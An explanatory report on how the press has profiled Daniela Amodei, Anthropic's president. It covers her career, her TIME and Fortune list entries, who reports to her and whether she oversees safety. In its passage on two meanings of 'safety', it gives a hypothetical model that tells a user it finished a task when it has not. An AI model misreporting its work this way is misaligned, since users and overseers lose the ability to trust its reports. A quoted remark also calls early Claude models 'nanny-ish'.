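# Daniela Amodei in the press: public recognition and profiles of her role at Anthropic

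## Who is Daniela Amodei, and how much attention does she get beside her brother?

Daniela Amodei is the president of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, and one of its seven founders. Her older brother, Dario Amodei, is the chief executive. She earned a degree in literature and worked in politics and then at the payments company Stripe. She moved into AI in 2018, when she joined OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT. Her brother is much better known, but since 2023 TIME and Fortune have put her on several of their lists of influential people, often together with him.

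### Before Anthropic

Daniela Amodei graduated from the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2009 with a BA in literature and a minor in politics, according to *Alumna and Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei and civil-rights activist Dolores Huerta*, a UC Santa Cruz notice about the siblings' place on a TIME list in 2026. *Dispatch from Anthropic*, journalist Josie Cox's (2026) short profile of Amodei's whole career for the news site The Persistent, adds that she held a scholarship there for classical flute. Cox, citing The New York Times, writes that just after university Amodei worked in international development and global health, then on a congressional campaign, then on Capitol Hill.

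Amodei worked on Matt Cartwright's 2012 campaign in Pennsylvania. According to *Daniela Amodei*, an entry in The Org's online directory of company staff, she recruited more than 80 volunteers as a field director and personally made 11,000 calls to voters. These figures read like claims on a CV and deserve about as much trust. After Cartwright won, she briefly managed his communications in Washington, according to the Wikipedia article *Daniela Amodei*.

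In 2013 she joined Stripe, then a little-known start-up that handled online payments for other businesses. According to Cox, she started as a technical recruiter and later managed risk programmes. Risk work at a payments company means deciding which businesses may use the service and catching those that use it for fraud or to sell things the company forbids. The Org says she managed 26 people across three teams, covering operations, user policy and underwriting. Twelve of them reported directly to her.

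She followed her brother to OpenAI in 2018, when it was still a fairly small research lab. Fortune's profile *Daniela Amodei*, written when she was 37, lists her first jobs there as engineering manager and vice president of people. According to the profile, she also managed the team during the development of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, before she moved into safety and policy.

Sources disagree about her last title at OpenAI. Fortune calls her senior vice president of safety and policy, while Cox, The Org and the Wikipedia article all say vice president, which is better supported. The three-to-one count probably overstates that support, since people who write profiles read Wikipedia and staff directories, and the three accounts may share a single origin. Her brother's rank is a weak further reason to prefer the lower title. He was vice president of research, according to ABC News'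 *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026), which cites Anthropic's website, and it would have been a little odd for OpenAI to give her a higher title while he was helping to lead the development of its main models. All four accounts agree that she ended her time at OpenAI as an executive for safety and policy.

### Two meanings of "safety"

AI companies use the word "safety" for two different jobs, and a title like hers could cover either or both.

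Trust and safety is the work of preventing misuse of a product and harm to its users. Most large online services have a team that writes the rules of use, looks for customers who break them, and closes accounts. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act on the values and intentions that people want them to have. Most of it is research on how to train a model to behave well and how to find out whether the training worked.

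Trust and safety work and alignment work call for different skills and usually for different people. When a fraudster gets a chatbot to write convincing letters to pensioners, the model has done exactly what its user asked, but there is still a trust and safety problem. A model that tells an honest user it has finished a task when it hasn't has an alignment problem, which closing the user's account wouldn't fix. The two jobs overlap because good training also helps a model turn the fraudster away.

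Amodei's years at Stripe prepared her for trust and safety work at an AI company, since deciding who may use a payment system is much the same kind of problem as deciding who may use a chatbot. Fortune lists trust and safety among the fields of her early career. Her route to safety research is harder to trace. She worked close to AI research when she managed the GPT-2 team, but none of the accounts of her career describe her as working as a researcher. So when a profile credits her with "safety" experience from OpenAI, the reader still has to work out whether it means trust and safety or research.

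### The company she helped to found

Sources differ on when she left OpenAI. Palazzolo (2026), in *Anthropic*, an organisation chart for the technology news site The Information, says all seven founders left in 2020. Cox and Fortune date both the departure and Anthropic's founding to 2021. The simplest explanation is that the group left late in 2020 and had the new company running in 2021.

According to Fortune's *Daniela and Dario Amodei*, the siblings reportedly left because they believed OpenAI had changed direction. Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), states without hedging that all seven wanted a company that more clearly put safety first. The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026) mentions disagreements over how to develop AI safely, but in its account of Dario's career. These accounts are compatible,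 but none explains what Daniela herself objected to at OpenAI, where safety was part of her job.

The other five founders are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Bilanz's *Die sieben Anthropic-Gründer, die kurz davor stehen, Multimilliardäre zu werden* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, lists them all. Three of the seven founders have doctorates and one used to be a journalist. Daniela is the only woman. When the company began, Dario became chief executive and Daniela president, while the others took charge of science, system architecture, computing, policy and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model.

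The founders own nearly equal parts of the company. ABC News, citing a financial filing, reports that each held between 3.6% and 3.7% of the voting common stock before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and that each planned to keep about 3.2%. Seven stakes of that size total a little over 22%, but the founders together keep 50.1% of the vote, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. The seven therefore control Anthropic as a group. Dario's higher standing comes from his office, since he owns no more of the company than the other six.

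Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose as well as the interests of shareholders. Anthropic (2026) describes its purpose as securing the benefits of AI and mitigating its risks. In a CNBC interview quoted by Huamani, Daniela explained that the founders expected to create great economic value and wanted the company's structure to require balancing that against "building things that are good for people".

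That duty obliges directors to weigh the public purpose, but it doesn't fix how much weight they must give it or require any particular safety measure. There is also little experience of how it works in listed companies. Huamani points out that few public benefit corporations have listed their shares, and that those few are far smaller than Anthropic. A company with this legal form can still be careless with its technology, so the form alone is weak evidence for a reputation for safety.

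Anthropic has grown very fast, from roughly 300 employees in December 2023 to around 3,000 by May 2026, by Palazzolo's figures. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, Rijo reports, up from $1.16 billion in the same months of 2025. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to *Daniela Amodei*, a later profile in Fortune. In May 2026 investors put in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic's valuation then exceeded OpenAI's for the first time.

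Anthropic confidentially sent draft papers for its share listing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June 2026, filed publicly on 26 October, and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50. The sale raised more than $81 billion, the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) in history. Hinchliffe (2026) notes in *After Anthropic's IPO, Daniela Amodei is now the world's 15th richest woman* that the rocket company SpaceX had set the previous record in June. Hinchliffe puts Anthropic's market value at $2 trillion, while Huamani puts it at $1.75 trillion. The two figures probably describe different moments, because Cox writes that the company reached $2 trillion only briefly on the first day, and Huamani's figure is the value after that day's trading.

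### How visible each sibling is

By then Dario Amodei was one of the most famous businessmen in the United States. On 28 September 2026 Axios profiled him in *AI's man of the moment* (Berkowitz, 2026), which called him the face of AI in America and the first thing people think of when they think of AI. It covered a few days in which a hostile memo about him circulated at the White House, Saturday Night Live aired a sketch about him, and President Trump invited him to dinner. Daniela does not appear in the article. A few days later Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* described him as the most visible leader in technology. The Week used CNN's phrase for him, "leader and figurehead", in its listing.

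Cox profiled Daniela in The Persistent on 23 November, four days after the largest share sale ever. Near the top, Cox writes, "There's a good chance you've never heard of her."

Neither Berkowitz nor Cox cites a poll. Both are giving their impressions, and a journalist profiling a less famous person has an obvious reason to tell readers that they don't know her yet. But other coverage of the listing fits what they wrote. ABC News published an explainer that day on who Dario Amodei is, with one sentence on Daniela that describes her as his sister and the company's "chair and president". (The cover of the prospectus for the share sale, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), lists her as president and co-founder. She does sit on the board, as does her brother.) In Mexico, the business magazine Expansión published an article on the other founders, Rodríguez's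 *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026). The title, which means "Dario Amodei did not create Anthropic alone", only makes sense as a correction for readers who thought he had.

Still, she is visible in the press. Fortune put both siblings on its cover in late 2025 and, in the accompanying newsletter, called her one of the most consequential female founders in technology (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, she gave ABC News an interview about the value of studying the humanities. On the day of the listing, she and her brother both spoke at the Nasdaq and talked to CNBC.

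General reporters less often make her the main subject of a story. The two articles that focused on her after the listing were both written with a special interest in women. Hinchliffe edits Fortune's coverage of powerful women and wrote in a daily newsletter on women who lead businesses, and Cox presents Amodei as one of the few women with power in AI. Readers who follow neither writer would have encountered her mainly as one name among seven, or as Dario Amodei's sister.

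Dario gets more attention partly because he is the chief executive, and reporters go to chief executives. The way the siblings divide the work probably contributes too. Fortune reports that Daniela runs daily operations and the commercial side, while Dario sets vision, strategy, research and policy. His work makes national news. In September 2026 he published a 3,800-word essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development, and he had already quarrelled in public with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Daniela's work, such as signing up corporate customers and keeping the company in order while it grows tenfold, is seldom a lead story.

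The number of interviews a person gives doesn't seem to determine who gets attention either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, does more press than Dario and better fits the usual mould of a chief executive, Berkowitz observes, yet Dario became the face of the technology, perhaps because he speaks so plainly about disaster. If so, fame in this industry goes to whoever gives the starkest warnings, and it is a poor measure of who matters inside a company. On 20 November, the day after ABC News gave Daniela a single sentence, Hinchliffe judged her to be the founder most central to Anthropic's business after Dario.

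## Which lists have named her, and what did they recognise?

TIME and Fortune have put Daniela Amodei on their lists at least eight times since 2023. Five times they named her together with her brother. The other three were on Fortune's Most Powerful Women list, a yearly ranking of women in business. Editors mostly cited facts about Anthropic, such as its growth and its emphasis on safety, and wrote very little about what she did herself.

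### TIME's first AI list

In September 2023, TIME published the first TIME100 AI, its yearly list of the 100 most influential people in artificial intelligence. *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) lists Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario under "Leaders", in a joint entry by Will Henshall and Billy Perrigo.

TIME's profile begins with how well the two get along. "Since we were kids, we've always felt very aligned," Daniela says. The writers use the remark to introduce the subject of AI alignment.

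Henshall and Perrigo credit Anthropic with pioneering research in mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to a brain scan that would spare developers from relying on a model's text output. They write that the Amodei siblings believe Anthropic approaches alignment more safely and responsibly than the other companies building the most advanced systems, but they don't offer their own judgment of that claim. The print version, which a library catalogue lists under Mandel, Park and colleagues (2023), also describes Anthropic's leaders as "notably less outspoken" than other well-known people in AI about the technology's potential benefits.

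This opening gives Daniela's age (36), her title and a childhood memory, but doesn't describe her job. The interpretability research that the writers praise wasn't her field; another founder took charge of it when the company began. A reader could learn from these paragraphs that she helps run a safety-minded company, but not how she does it.

TIME printed a single line, "CEO & President, Anthropic", under the names of Dario and Daniela Amodei. A few days later, Princeton University's *TIME magazine's TIME100 artificial intelligence list honors six Princetonians* (2023) described Dario, who took his doctorate there, as "CEO and president of Anthropic". Whoever wrote the notice probably copied TIME's line and took both titles to be his. The mistake is small, but it credits Daniela's position as president to her brother, even though the list honoured them both.

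### Dario alone, then both again

The following year TIME gave Dario an entry of his own, *Dario Amodei* (2024), in which Perrigo, again the writer, never mentions Daniela. He starts with Dario's research on scaling laws, the observation that AI models reliably improve with more data and computing power, then describes what Anthropic had done "under Amodei". The company had given the British government's AI Safety Institute early access to a version of Claude 3.5 for testing, and was the first AI company to say publicly that it had given such access. It was also the first to commit to building safety measures in proportion to a new model's risks before training the model. Perrigo adds that Anthropic expected nearly $850 million in revenue that year.

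Only the scaling laws are a personal achievement. The rest is the company's work, and the revenue comes from the commercial side, which Fortune says Daniela runs. Perrigo could have written much the same text under both names, as he and Henshall had the year before. He does not explain in it why Daniela's name no longer appears.

In 2025 Dario appeared without her on the TIME100, the magazine's older list of the 100 most influential people in any field. He also had his own entry among the leaders in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025), but Daniela was not in that group. The AI list also included Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, among its "Innovators".

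That December TIME made the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year. According to Fortune's *Time names the Architects of AI* (2025), the magazine deliberately chose people over the technology, specifically the individuals who "imagined, designed, and built AI". One of the covers is a painting that imitates a famous photograph of construction workers eating lunch on a steel beam above a city. The German broadcaster DW names the eight people on it: Mark Zuckerberg, Lisa Su, Elon Musk, Jensen Huang, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Fei-Fei Li. They are chief executives and one celebrated scientist. Daniela isn't on the cover, and neither is Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

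Daniela and Dario Amodei were both on the TIME100 in April 2026. Business Today's *Sundar Pichai, Dario Amodei, Neal Mohan are among top tech leaders* (2026), an Indian magazine's summary of the list, puts the siblings under one heading and mentions their $380 billion company, its chatbot Claude, and tensions with the Pentagon over military use. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sundar Pichai, MrBeast, Sarah Friar, Dario Amodei, & Neal Mohan*, writes that TIME recognised them for "developing and regulating artificial intelligence" and as leaders of the movement for responsible AI. "Regulating" is an odd word for a company's work, and it may be Kanchwala's rather than TIME's. Both summaries name Dario in the headline but Daniela only in the text.

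UC Santa Cruz's notice names Daniela in the headline and says she founded Anthropic "alongside her brother". The university attributed the honour to the siblings' place at the centre of the debate about guardrails, usage and safety. Princeton had written about its own graduate in the same way in 2023, so neither notice is much of a guide to which sibling TIME had in mind.

In August 2026, TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) again listed them among the leaders in a shared entry by Perrigo. The line under their names was now "Co-founders, Anthropic", which accurately presents them as equals in founding the company but omits the one detail about her present job that the 2023 line had contained. Jack Clark, another of the seven founders, had his own entry on the same list (TIME's *Jack Clark*, 2026).

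### Fortune's two rankings

Fortune has included Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario in joint entries on its Most Powerful People list, and has honoured Daniela separately on another list. In 2024 Fortune explained the joint choice by saying that few organisations could afford to train the most advanced generative AI models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only American ones outside Big Tech still doing so.

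Fortune's 2025 text, *Dario and Daniela Amodei*, is largely about money. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2 billion, a funding round led by the investment firm Lightspeed had raised another $3.5 billion, and Claude had become a serious rival to ChatGPT. There is some irony in the list of investors, because the same text says the siblings left OpenAI out of concern that its partnership with Microsoft would compromise safety. Fortune states this motive as fact, but the short entry names nobody who could confirm it. A year earlier, Fortune had been vaguer about their motives and had used the word "reportedly".

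Daniela rose from 94th in 2024 to 22nd in 2026 on Fortune's Most Powerful Women list. The 2024 entry is the most personal of the three. In it, Fortune followed her career from political campaigns to Anthropic and called her "one of the few female leaders" in generative AI. The 2025 entry focused mainly on the company. Fortune wrote that she "helps lead" a business at the forefront of AI, then described its valuation and its close relationship with Amazon.

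Fortune's 2026 entry starts with Anthropic's growth. A funding round in February had valued the company at $380 billion, more than six times its value a year earlier, and its programming tool Claude Code alone was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. Fortune then says that her duties as president include "safety and trust", and that a reputation for both had been crucial during the company's clash with the Pentagon. Of the reasons the two magazines have given for listing her, this comes closest to crediting her with something specific, though it is only one clause in a paragraph about growth.

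Her title was the same in 2024 and 2026, so her rise of 72 places very likely reflects mainly Anthropic's growth. The ranking is still reasonable, since a person who helps run a $380 billion company has more power than one who helps run a much smaller one.

| Year | List | Form of entry | Reason or description given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | TIME100 AI | Joint | Interpretability research; the siblings' belief in their safer approach |
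| 2024 | Fortune, Most Powerful People | Joint | One of two US firms outside Big Tech still training leading models |
| 2024 | Fortune, Most Powerful Women | Daniela alone, No. 94 | Her career; one of few women leading in generative AI |
| 2025 | Fortune, Most Powerful People | Joint | Funding; Claude as a rival to ChatGPT |
| 2025 | Fortune, Most Powerful Women | Daniela alone | Helps lead the company; its valuation and tie to Amazon |
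| 2026 | TIME100 | Both siblings named | Company's value, Claude and responsible AI, by Business Today's and Kanchwala's accounts |
| 2026 | Fortune, Most Powerful Women | Daniela alone, No. 22 | Company's growth; duties including safety and trust |
| 2026 | TIME100 AI | Joint | "Co-founders, Anthropic" |

### What a joint entry shows

A joint entry might mean that the editors think two people run a company together and deserve equal credit, or that they wanted the chief executive and thought his sister added to the story. The entries don't show which, but comparing them with how TIME treated other companies helps a little.

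The Amodeis shared one of the 24 entries under "Leaders" in TIME's 2023 list, the only one with two people in it. TIME did not limit each company to one entry. It gave separate entries to Altman and Brockman of OpenAI, to Hassabis and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, and to Kevin Scott and Jaime Teevan of Microsoft. Brockman held the same position at OpenAI that Daniela held at Anthropic, and Ibrahim, as chief operating officer, was also second to a more famous chief executive. The Amodeis probably shared an entry because they are siblings, unlike the other pairs. Henshall and Perrigo opened the entry with the family tie.

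By 2026 TIME had also put Brockman in a shared entry, with Altman and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Brockman was president of OpenAI on both lists, so the move from a single entry to a shared one looks more like a change in how the editors wanted to cover the company than a loss of rank. Joint entries are also ordinary on the TIME100, where two doctors, Kiran Musunuru and Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas, had one in 2026. Daniela's shared entry is therefore poor evidence either that the editors thought less of her or that they saw her as her brother's equal.

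TIME chose Dario without Daniela for its AI lists of 2024 and 2025, the TIME100 of 2025 and the Person of the Year cover. Across the two magazines, Daniela has appeared without him only in Fortune's Most Powerful Women ranking, which excludes men. When Fortune's editors could consider both siblings for the same list, in 2024 and 2025, they paired them. Her place in the women's ranking shows how Fortune compares her with other women in business, but not whether she would make a general list without Dario.

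Daniela's position as president explains some of this, because lists of powerful people lean heavily towards chief executives. Neither she nor Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the AI leaders of 2025, when OpenAI's places went to Altman and to Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications. Both presidents returned in 2026, in shared entries. An editor who left Daniela out in 2025 may have had no opinion of her and simply been looking for the people at the top.

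Editors also change their minds about the less famous member of a pair, sometimes decades late. Jacobs (2026), in *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100*, recalls that when TIME put the farmworkers' leader Cesar Chavez on its cover in 1969, the article described Dolores Huerta as a "tiny, tough assistant". In 2026 Huerta was on the TIME100 in her own right. A list entry therefore shows what editors thought of someone in a given year.

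### How TIME chooses, and who owns it

"There is no single metric that defines influence," writes Sam Jacobs, TIME's editor-in-chief, of the 2026 TIME100. The staff poll editors, reporters and sources around the world, consider recommendations that people send in, and let the year's big stories guide the selection. Anthropic was one of those stories in the spring of 2026 because of its valuation and its quarrel with the Pentagon, and that may be enough to explain the siblings' joint appearance.

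Jacobs described the first AI list, in a passage that Princeton University quotes, as "a map of the relationships and power centers driving the development of AI". Such a list will naturally include the people in charge of Anthropic, and compiling it doesn't require anyone to work out which of them did what. Being named on such a list also doesn't mean that a person has behaved well, since, as DW points out, past choices for Person of the Year include Hitler and Stalin.

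The State of AI (2026), a small website, objects that a process which starts by asking prominent people for names will end up measuring prominence. "Visibility arrives well after the work does," its critic writes. The criticism is fair but a little overstated, because TIME also lists lesser-known people. The 2024 edition, for instance, included Kauna Malgwi, who chaired the Nigerian chapter of a content moderators' union. The objection applies more strongly to Daniela Amodei, because her work is mostly inside the company, and reporters and their sources will hear less about it than about her brother's essays.

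The four AI lists are also less independent of one another than they look. Perrigo wrote the entries on Dario or on both siblings in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and co-wrote the one in 2023. Editors made the final selection, and Perrigo may well know Anthropic better than most reporters. Still, the four entries reflect one magazine's judgement and, to a large extent, one reporter's account of the company.

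TIME also has a financial connection to Anthropic. Its owner and co-chair, Marc Benioff, is the chief executive of Salesforce, a business software company that has invested in Anthropic. TIME disclosed this in a note beneath Dario's entry in 2024. Benioff therefore stands to gain if Anthropic does well, and praise in TIME presumably helps the company. TIME's list has also included executives of Salesforce's own AI business, Clara Shih in 2023 and Adam Evans in 2025.

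None of this proves that the tie affected the choice of the Amodeis. By 2023 Anthropic was one of very few companies building the most advanced models, and a list of AI leaders without anyone from it would have looked strange. Fortune, a separate magazine, also named the siblings. Perrigo's 2024 text shows some scepticism too. He sets out Dario's case that a laboratory must build powerful models in order to make them safe, then writes, "That argument may be true, but it's also good for business." The connection is a reason for some caution about TIME's praise of the company, but it has no bearing on which sibling gets the credit, because the value of Salesforce's shares in Anthropic doesn't depend on whether TIME names one Amodei or both.

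## What do the profiles say she does at Anthropic?

Most profiles say that Daniela Amodei runs Anthropic day to day and manages its commercial side, while her brother Dario sets the company's direction. In June 2026, Bloomberg and Fortune wrote that nearly all of Anthropic's senior leaders report to her. Most of this information comes from the siblings, and reporters have attributed very few specific decisions to her.

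### How the siblings divide the work

The usual description comes from Fortune's December 2025 cover story, *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025), which also puts Dario in charge of research and policy. Kahn names no source for this split but interviewed both siblings. Daniela told Kahn that they were "like yin and yang" in their roles and "extremely aligned" on values. Hinchliffe (2025) described the same split in *What to know about Anthropic cofounder Daniela Amodei*, a newsletter article that came out on the same day as Kahn's story and drew on it, so the two articles amount to one account.

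Daniela's conversation with Kahn fits that description. She discussed Claude's prices, how Anthropic manages with fewer chips than its rivals, and hiring. She said she had probably been the leader "most skeptical and scared" of the company's rate of growth, and Hinchliffe concludes from this that she "seems to be a cautious leader". That may be true, but Anthropic kept growing very fast, and neither article mentions anything she slowed down.

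Both siblings told Kahn that they had learned to step back. Dario used to work directly on training the models with Jared Kaplan, the head of research. Daniela says he is now "injecting high-level ideas". The story's most concrete detail about her own management also comes from her. She says she used to leap in and help solve the problems people brought her, but now she asks herself what one thing they should take back to their teams.

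Company culture is harder to credit to either Daniela or Dario alone. Daniela told Kahn that the culture had held up partly because all seven founders still work at Anthropic, in different parts of the company. In June 2026 Fortune presented the culture largely as Dario's work, done through talks called "Dario Vision Quests" that he gives to all staff every two weeks. Dario used "we" when he praised how well the company had held together.

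### Who reports to her

Fore (2026), in *Dario Amodei only has 1 direct report, his chief of staff*, wrote in Fortune on 18 June that only the chief of staff reports to Dario and every other senior leader at Anthropic reports to Daniela. Fore cites only one source for this, an interview Dario gave to Bloomberg. Earlier that month, 李 made the same claim on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, also crediting Bloomberg, in *Anthropic CEO：我只有1个直接下属，其余全交给妹妹* (roughly, "I have only one direct report and leave the rest to my sister").

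The interview was for The Circuit, a Bloomberg programme in which Emily Chang met both siblings. In the transcript of the episode, *Inside Anthropic* (2026), the claim comes from Chang. She says "All the leadership team reports to you", apparently to Daniela, and gets a yes. She tells Dario "No one reports to you", and he doesn't dispute it, calling the arrangement "incredibly freeing". When Chang asks whether his sister does all the work, he brings up what he has had to go through, which Fore takes to mean the negotiations with the Pentagon. The chief of staff doesn't come up in this exchange, but according to 李, Dario mentioned that exception to Chang too.

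The claim has a decent source, because the people it concerns accepted it on camera. But nobody in the exchange says who belongs to the "leadership team", and Fortune stretched the claim a little. Its headline has "everyone else" reporting to Daniela, and Fore later writes that she manages the rest of a workforce of more than 2,000. Fore also writes that Dario has managed only one person "all this time", which neither Chang nor Dario said in that exchange. *The Face Behind Anthropic’s Success*, from the newsletter The AI Corner, later repeated Fortune's report and called Daniela probably the most important person in the company's success. All of these accounts go back to Bloomberg's one interview, though someone who read them all might think the claim had several sources.

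Taken literally, the claim covers the research and safety teams, so Kaplan would report to Daniela even though Dario is responsible for research. None of these reports names him, or the head of any safety team, as someone she manages directly. But a head of research can take scientific direction from one person and get performance reviews and a budget from another. In an interview at Stanford's business school, which McDowell (2026) introduces, Daniela recalled that at OpenAI she and Dario had managed all of Anthropic's other founders, most of whom had reported to both of them. It is therefore plausible that the heads of research and safety report to her, but nobody has confirmed it.

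Fortune also asked Eric Lee, who teaches management at Texas A&M University, why such different structures work. The average chief executive manages around 10 people, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia about 60. Lee supposed that Anthropic has fewer roles and areas of expertise at the top than Nvidia, and so "can get away with just one". This doesn't quite explain it, because Anthropic's other senior leaders still need a manager, and that manager is Daniela. Fore doesn't say how many of them there are, though that number would be more informative about her job than the number who report to Dario.

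She also chairs Anthropic's board, which the magazine profiles leave out. The company's share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), names her as chairperson, so ABC News was right to call her "chair and president". A board normally supervises the chief executive, who at Anthropic is her brother. Chairing it gives her less power over him than it might seem to, because the company's rules let a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elect most of the directors.

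### Does she run safety?

In November 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Hinchliffe again described Daniela's job, this time as overseeing safety, trust, and "much of" the company's commercial strategy and daily management. Hinchliffe names no source for the description.

The new wording conflicts with the earlier accounts in two ways. In 2025, Kahn and Hinchliffe both described her as running the whole commercial side and all daily operations, without the qualifier "much of", and neither listed safety among her duties. The new wording also fits awkwardly with the June report. If every senior leader but one reports to her, it is hard to see who does the rest of the daily management.

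Amodei's job may have changed as the company grew, or Hinchliffe may have been more careful the second time. The mention of safety isn't entirely new, since Fortune's ranking of powerful women had already credited Amodei with it that year. Hinchliffe covers that ranking, so the two descriptions probably share an origin.

"Safety" here could mean either trust and safety or alignment. Kahn describes a safeguards department under Dave Orr that screens users' requests, monitors Claude's answers and investigates suspicious customers. Most of that is trust and safety work, which would fit well under someone who runs operations. Alignment would fit better with Dario's responsibility for research.

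When Daniela defined safety at Stanford, she also leaned towards trust and safety. She called it "radical responsibility" for the technology and gave examples: keeping people from using AI to make chemical and biological weapons or wage cyberwarfare, protecting children, looking after users' wellbeing, and guarding against misinformation. She said Anthropic had learned from safety and security teams at earlier technology companies. She did not mention models that deceive people or pursue the wrong goals. One answer to students is weak evidence about her job, but it makes it more likely that the safety work she oversees is mostly trust and safety.

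### Bloomberg's interview with both siblings

The narrator of The Circuit introduces Dario as the "visionary" and Daniela as the "operator" who puts his thoughts into action. Going by the transcript, Chang's questions largely follow those roles. She asks Dario why he left OpenAI, why Anthropic chose business customers over consumers, and whether Claude played a part in a missile strike that reportedly killed more than 150 people at a girls' school in Iran. She asks Daniela about her brother, such as what he was like as a child.

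She gives one substantial answer under her own name, about work. Dario worries about high unemployment, while she is "a little bit more hopeful" that people will find meaningful things to do. In medicine, for example, she expects AI to become good at diagnosis but says patients will still need a doctor to examine them and ask how they are coping.

The transcript attributes only four remarks to her, but it is unreliable about who spoke. It seems to be machine-generated, and it spells the family's name as "Amadei" in places. It credits Dario with explaining why he "chose to go to Anthropic", which is odd because he co-founded the company. The speaker was more likely Boris Cherny, the engineer behind Claude Code, who had just told Chang how he came to join. Another answer attributed to Dario may be Daniela's. It describes social media companies that cared only about growth and left young women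 with eating disorders, a point she made in similar words at Stanford.

She may also be the person who talks about Claude's values in the programme, although the transcript attributes those answers to Dario too. The speaker describes Claude's manner as "professional warmth" and laughs at early versions for being "nanny-ish". When asked whose values go into Claude, the speaker admits that there is no universal standard of what is helpful or harmless, so Anthropic draws on documents such as the UN Declaration of Human Rights and has begun asking religious leaders which values different faiths share. The speaker also refers to "our researchers", which sounds more like Daniela than Dario, who is a researcher himself. This evidence is not conclusive, but if the answers are hers, anyone who relies on the transcript will credit her brother with her account of how Anthropic chooses Claude's values.

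### Her own account of the job

The Stanford interview is Daniela Amodei's fullest account of her work. Gintare Zukauskaite, a business student, interviewed her in front of an audience earlier in 2026, and the school published the conversation in late June. Daniela said, "I'm a career manager," and added that she spends most of her time with people.

She said that many of the people who report to her have done so for three or four years, which supports the idea that she manages much of the leadership. When she writes their performance reviews, she gives Claude their earlier reviews and asks it to find patterns she has missed, such as a problem that she and an employee have kept returning to for years. She also meets customers, and she said that chief executives in business meetings ask her what their daughters should study at university.

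When she hires for non-engineering jobs, she looks for curious, smart people who want to learn and help. Most managers would say the same, and she gave no example of someone she had hired or turned down. She was more specific about founders, who she said need to know how to argue with each other and should check that they have the same company in mind. She also suggested going on holiday with a potential co-founder before starting a company together.

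She also spoke about her lack of technical training. She said she would study literature again, and she imagined someone reading her CV and wondering, "What is this lady actually good at?" Journalists like this theme. Cox, or an editor, introduces her as a "former English literature student", and her ABC News interview was about the humanities too. It makes a good story, encourages students who fear that AI will make their degrees worthless, and is convenient for a company that sells AI.

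Her degree explains little about how she came to run a large technology company. She explained at Stanford that she had worked with engineers at Stripe for almost six years by the time she joined OpenAI, and that she asked patient colleagues questions until she understood. She said she couldn't have trained OpenAI's early language models herself, but that she brought skills the researchers lacked. Profiles that focus on her degree tend to say little about the years when she learned to manage technical people.

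### Decisions with her name on them

Reporters rarely say that Daniela made a particular decision. Kahn writes that Dario decided to drop two law firms that had struck settlements with President Trump, but doesn't credit her with any comparable decision. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic made an unpopular cut to the number of requests its paying subscribers could make, which Kahn calls "in essence, a stealth price hike". Daniela answered for it, acknowledging that the company had communicated its price changes badly and saying that pricing in the industry was "like an acid trip". She may well have approved the change, since she oversees the commercial side, but Kahn doesn't say so.

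At Stanford she said "we" when she discussed important decisions, such as the founders' choice to make Anthropic a public benefit corporation and the company's decisions to keep advertisements out of Claude and hold back its Mythos model because of what it could do in a cyberattack. This may be modesty or an accurate account of how seven founders make decisions, but either way her remarks don't give reporters a decision to credit to her alone.

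Quotations in company announcements are even weaker evidence, because a chair ordinarily speaks for the board when a new director joins. When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic quoted Daniela praising him, but the trust that elects most of the directors had appointed him. She also welcomed the former General Motors executive Chris Liddell in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026).

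Much of this coverage rests on friendly interviews. At Stanford, Zukauskaite asked Daniela how she managed the tension between safety and revenue. Daniela replied that the two conflict less than people expect, though she admitted that customers were impatient for Mythos, and the conversation moved on to jobs. Afterwards, Zukauskaite said she had never met a leader "so humble, so warm, so open". Bloomberg's programme was tougher, but its hardest questions, about war and the Pentagon, were for Dario.

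The complaint applies less to reporting on the company as a whole. Kahn spoke to customers and used financial forecasts obtained by The Information. Kahn also used a message to staff, published by Wired, in which Dario explained why he was reluctantly seeking money from Gulf states. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company's prospectus plays down the dangers of its technology. This work doesn't depend on the siblings' goodwill, but it deals with Anthropic's money, its governance and Dario's reasoning. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep running the company together, and the main findings of the piece don't single out Daniela.

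Interviews are good enough evidence for some claims about her, such as who reports to whom, because she and Dario know the answer and thousands of employees could contradict them if they got it wrong. The people who work for her are better placed to judge whether she manages well. Kahn quotes four other Anthropic executives, but none of them talks about her. The closest these interviews come to her staff's opinion is a story she told at Stanford. She said she gives Claude the feedback her direct reports write about her, and it sometimes tells her, kindly, that she hasn't improved on something in the past year.

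## How much influence on Anthropic's safety reputation do reporters credit her with, and is it shown?

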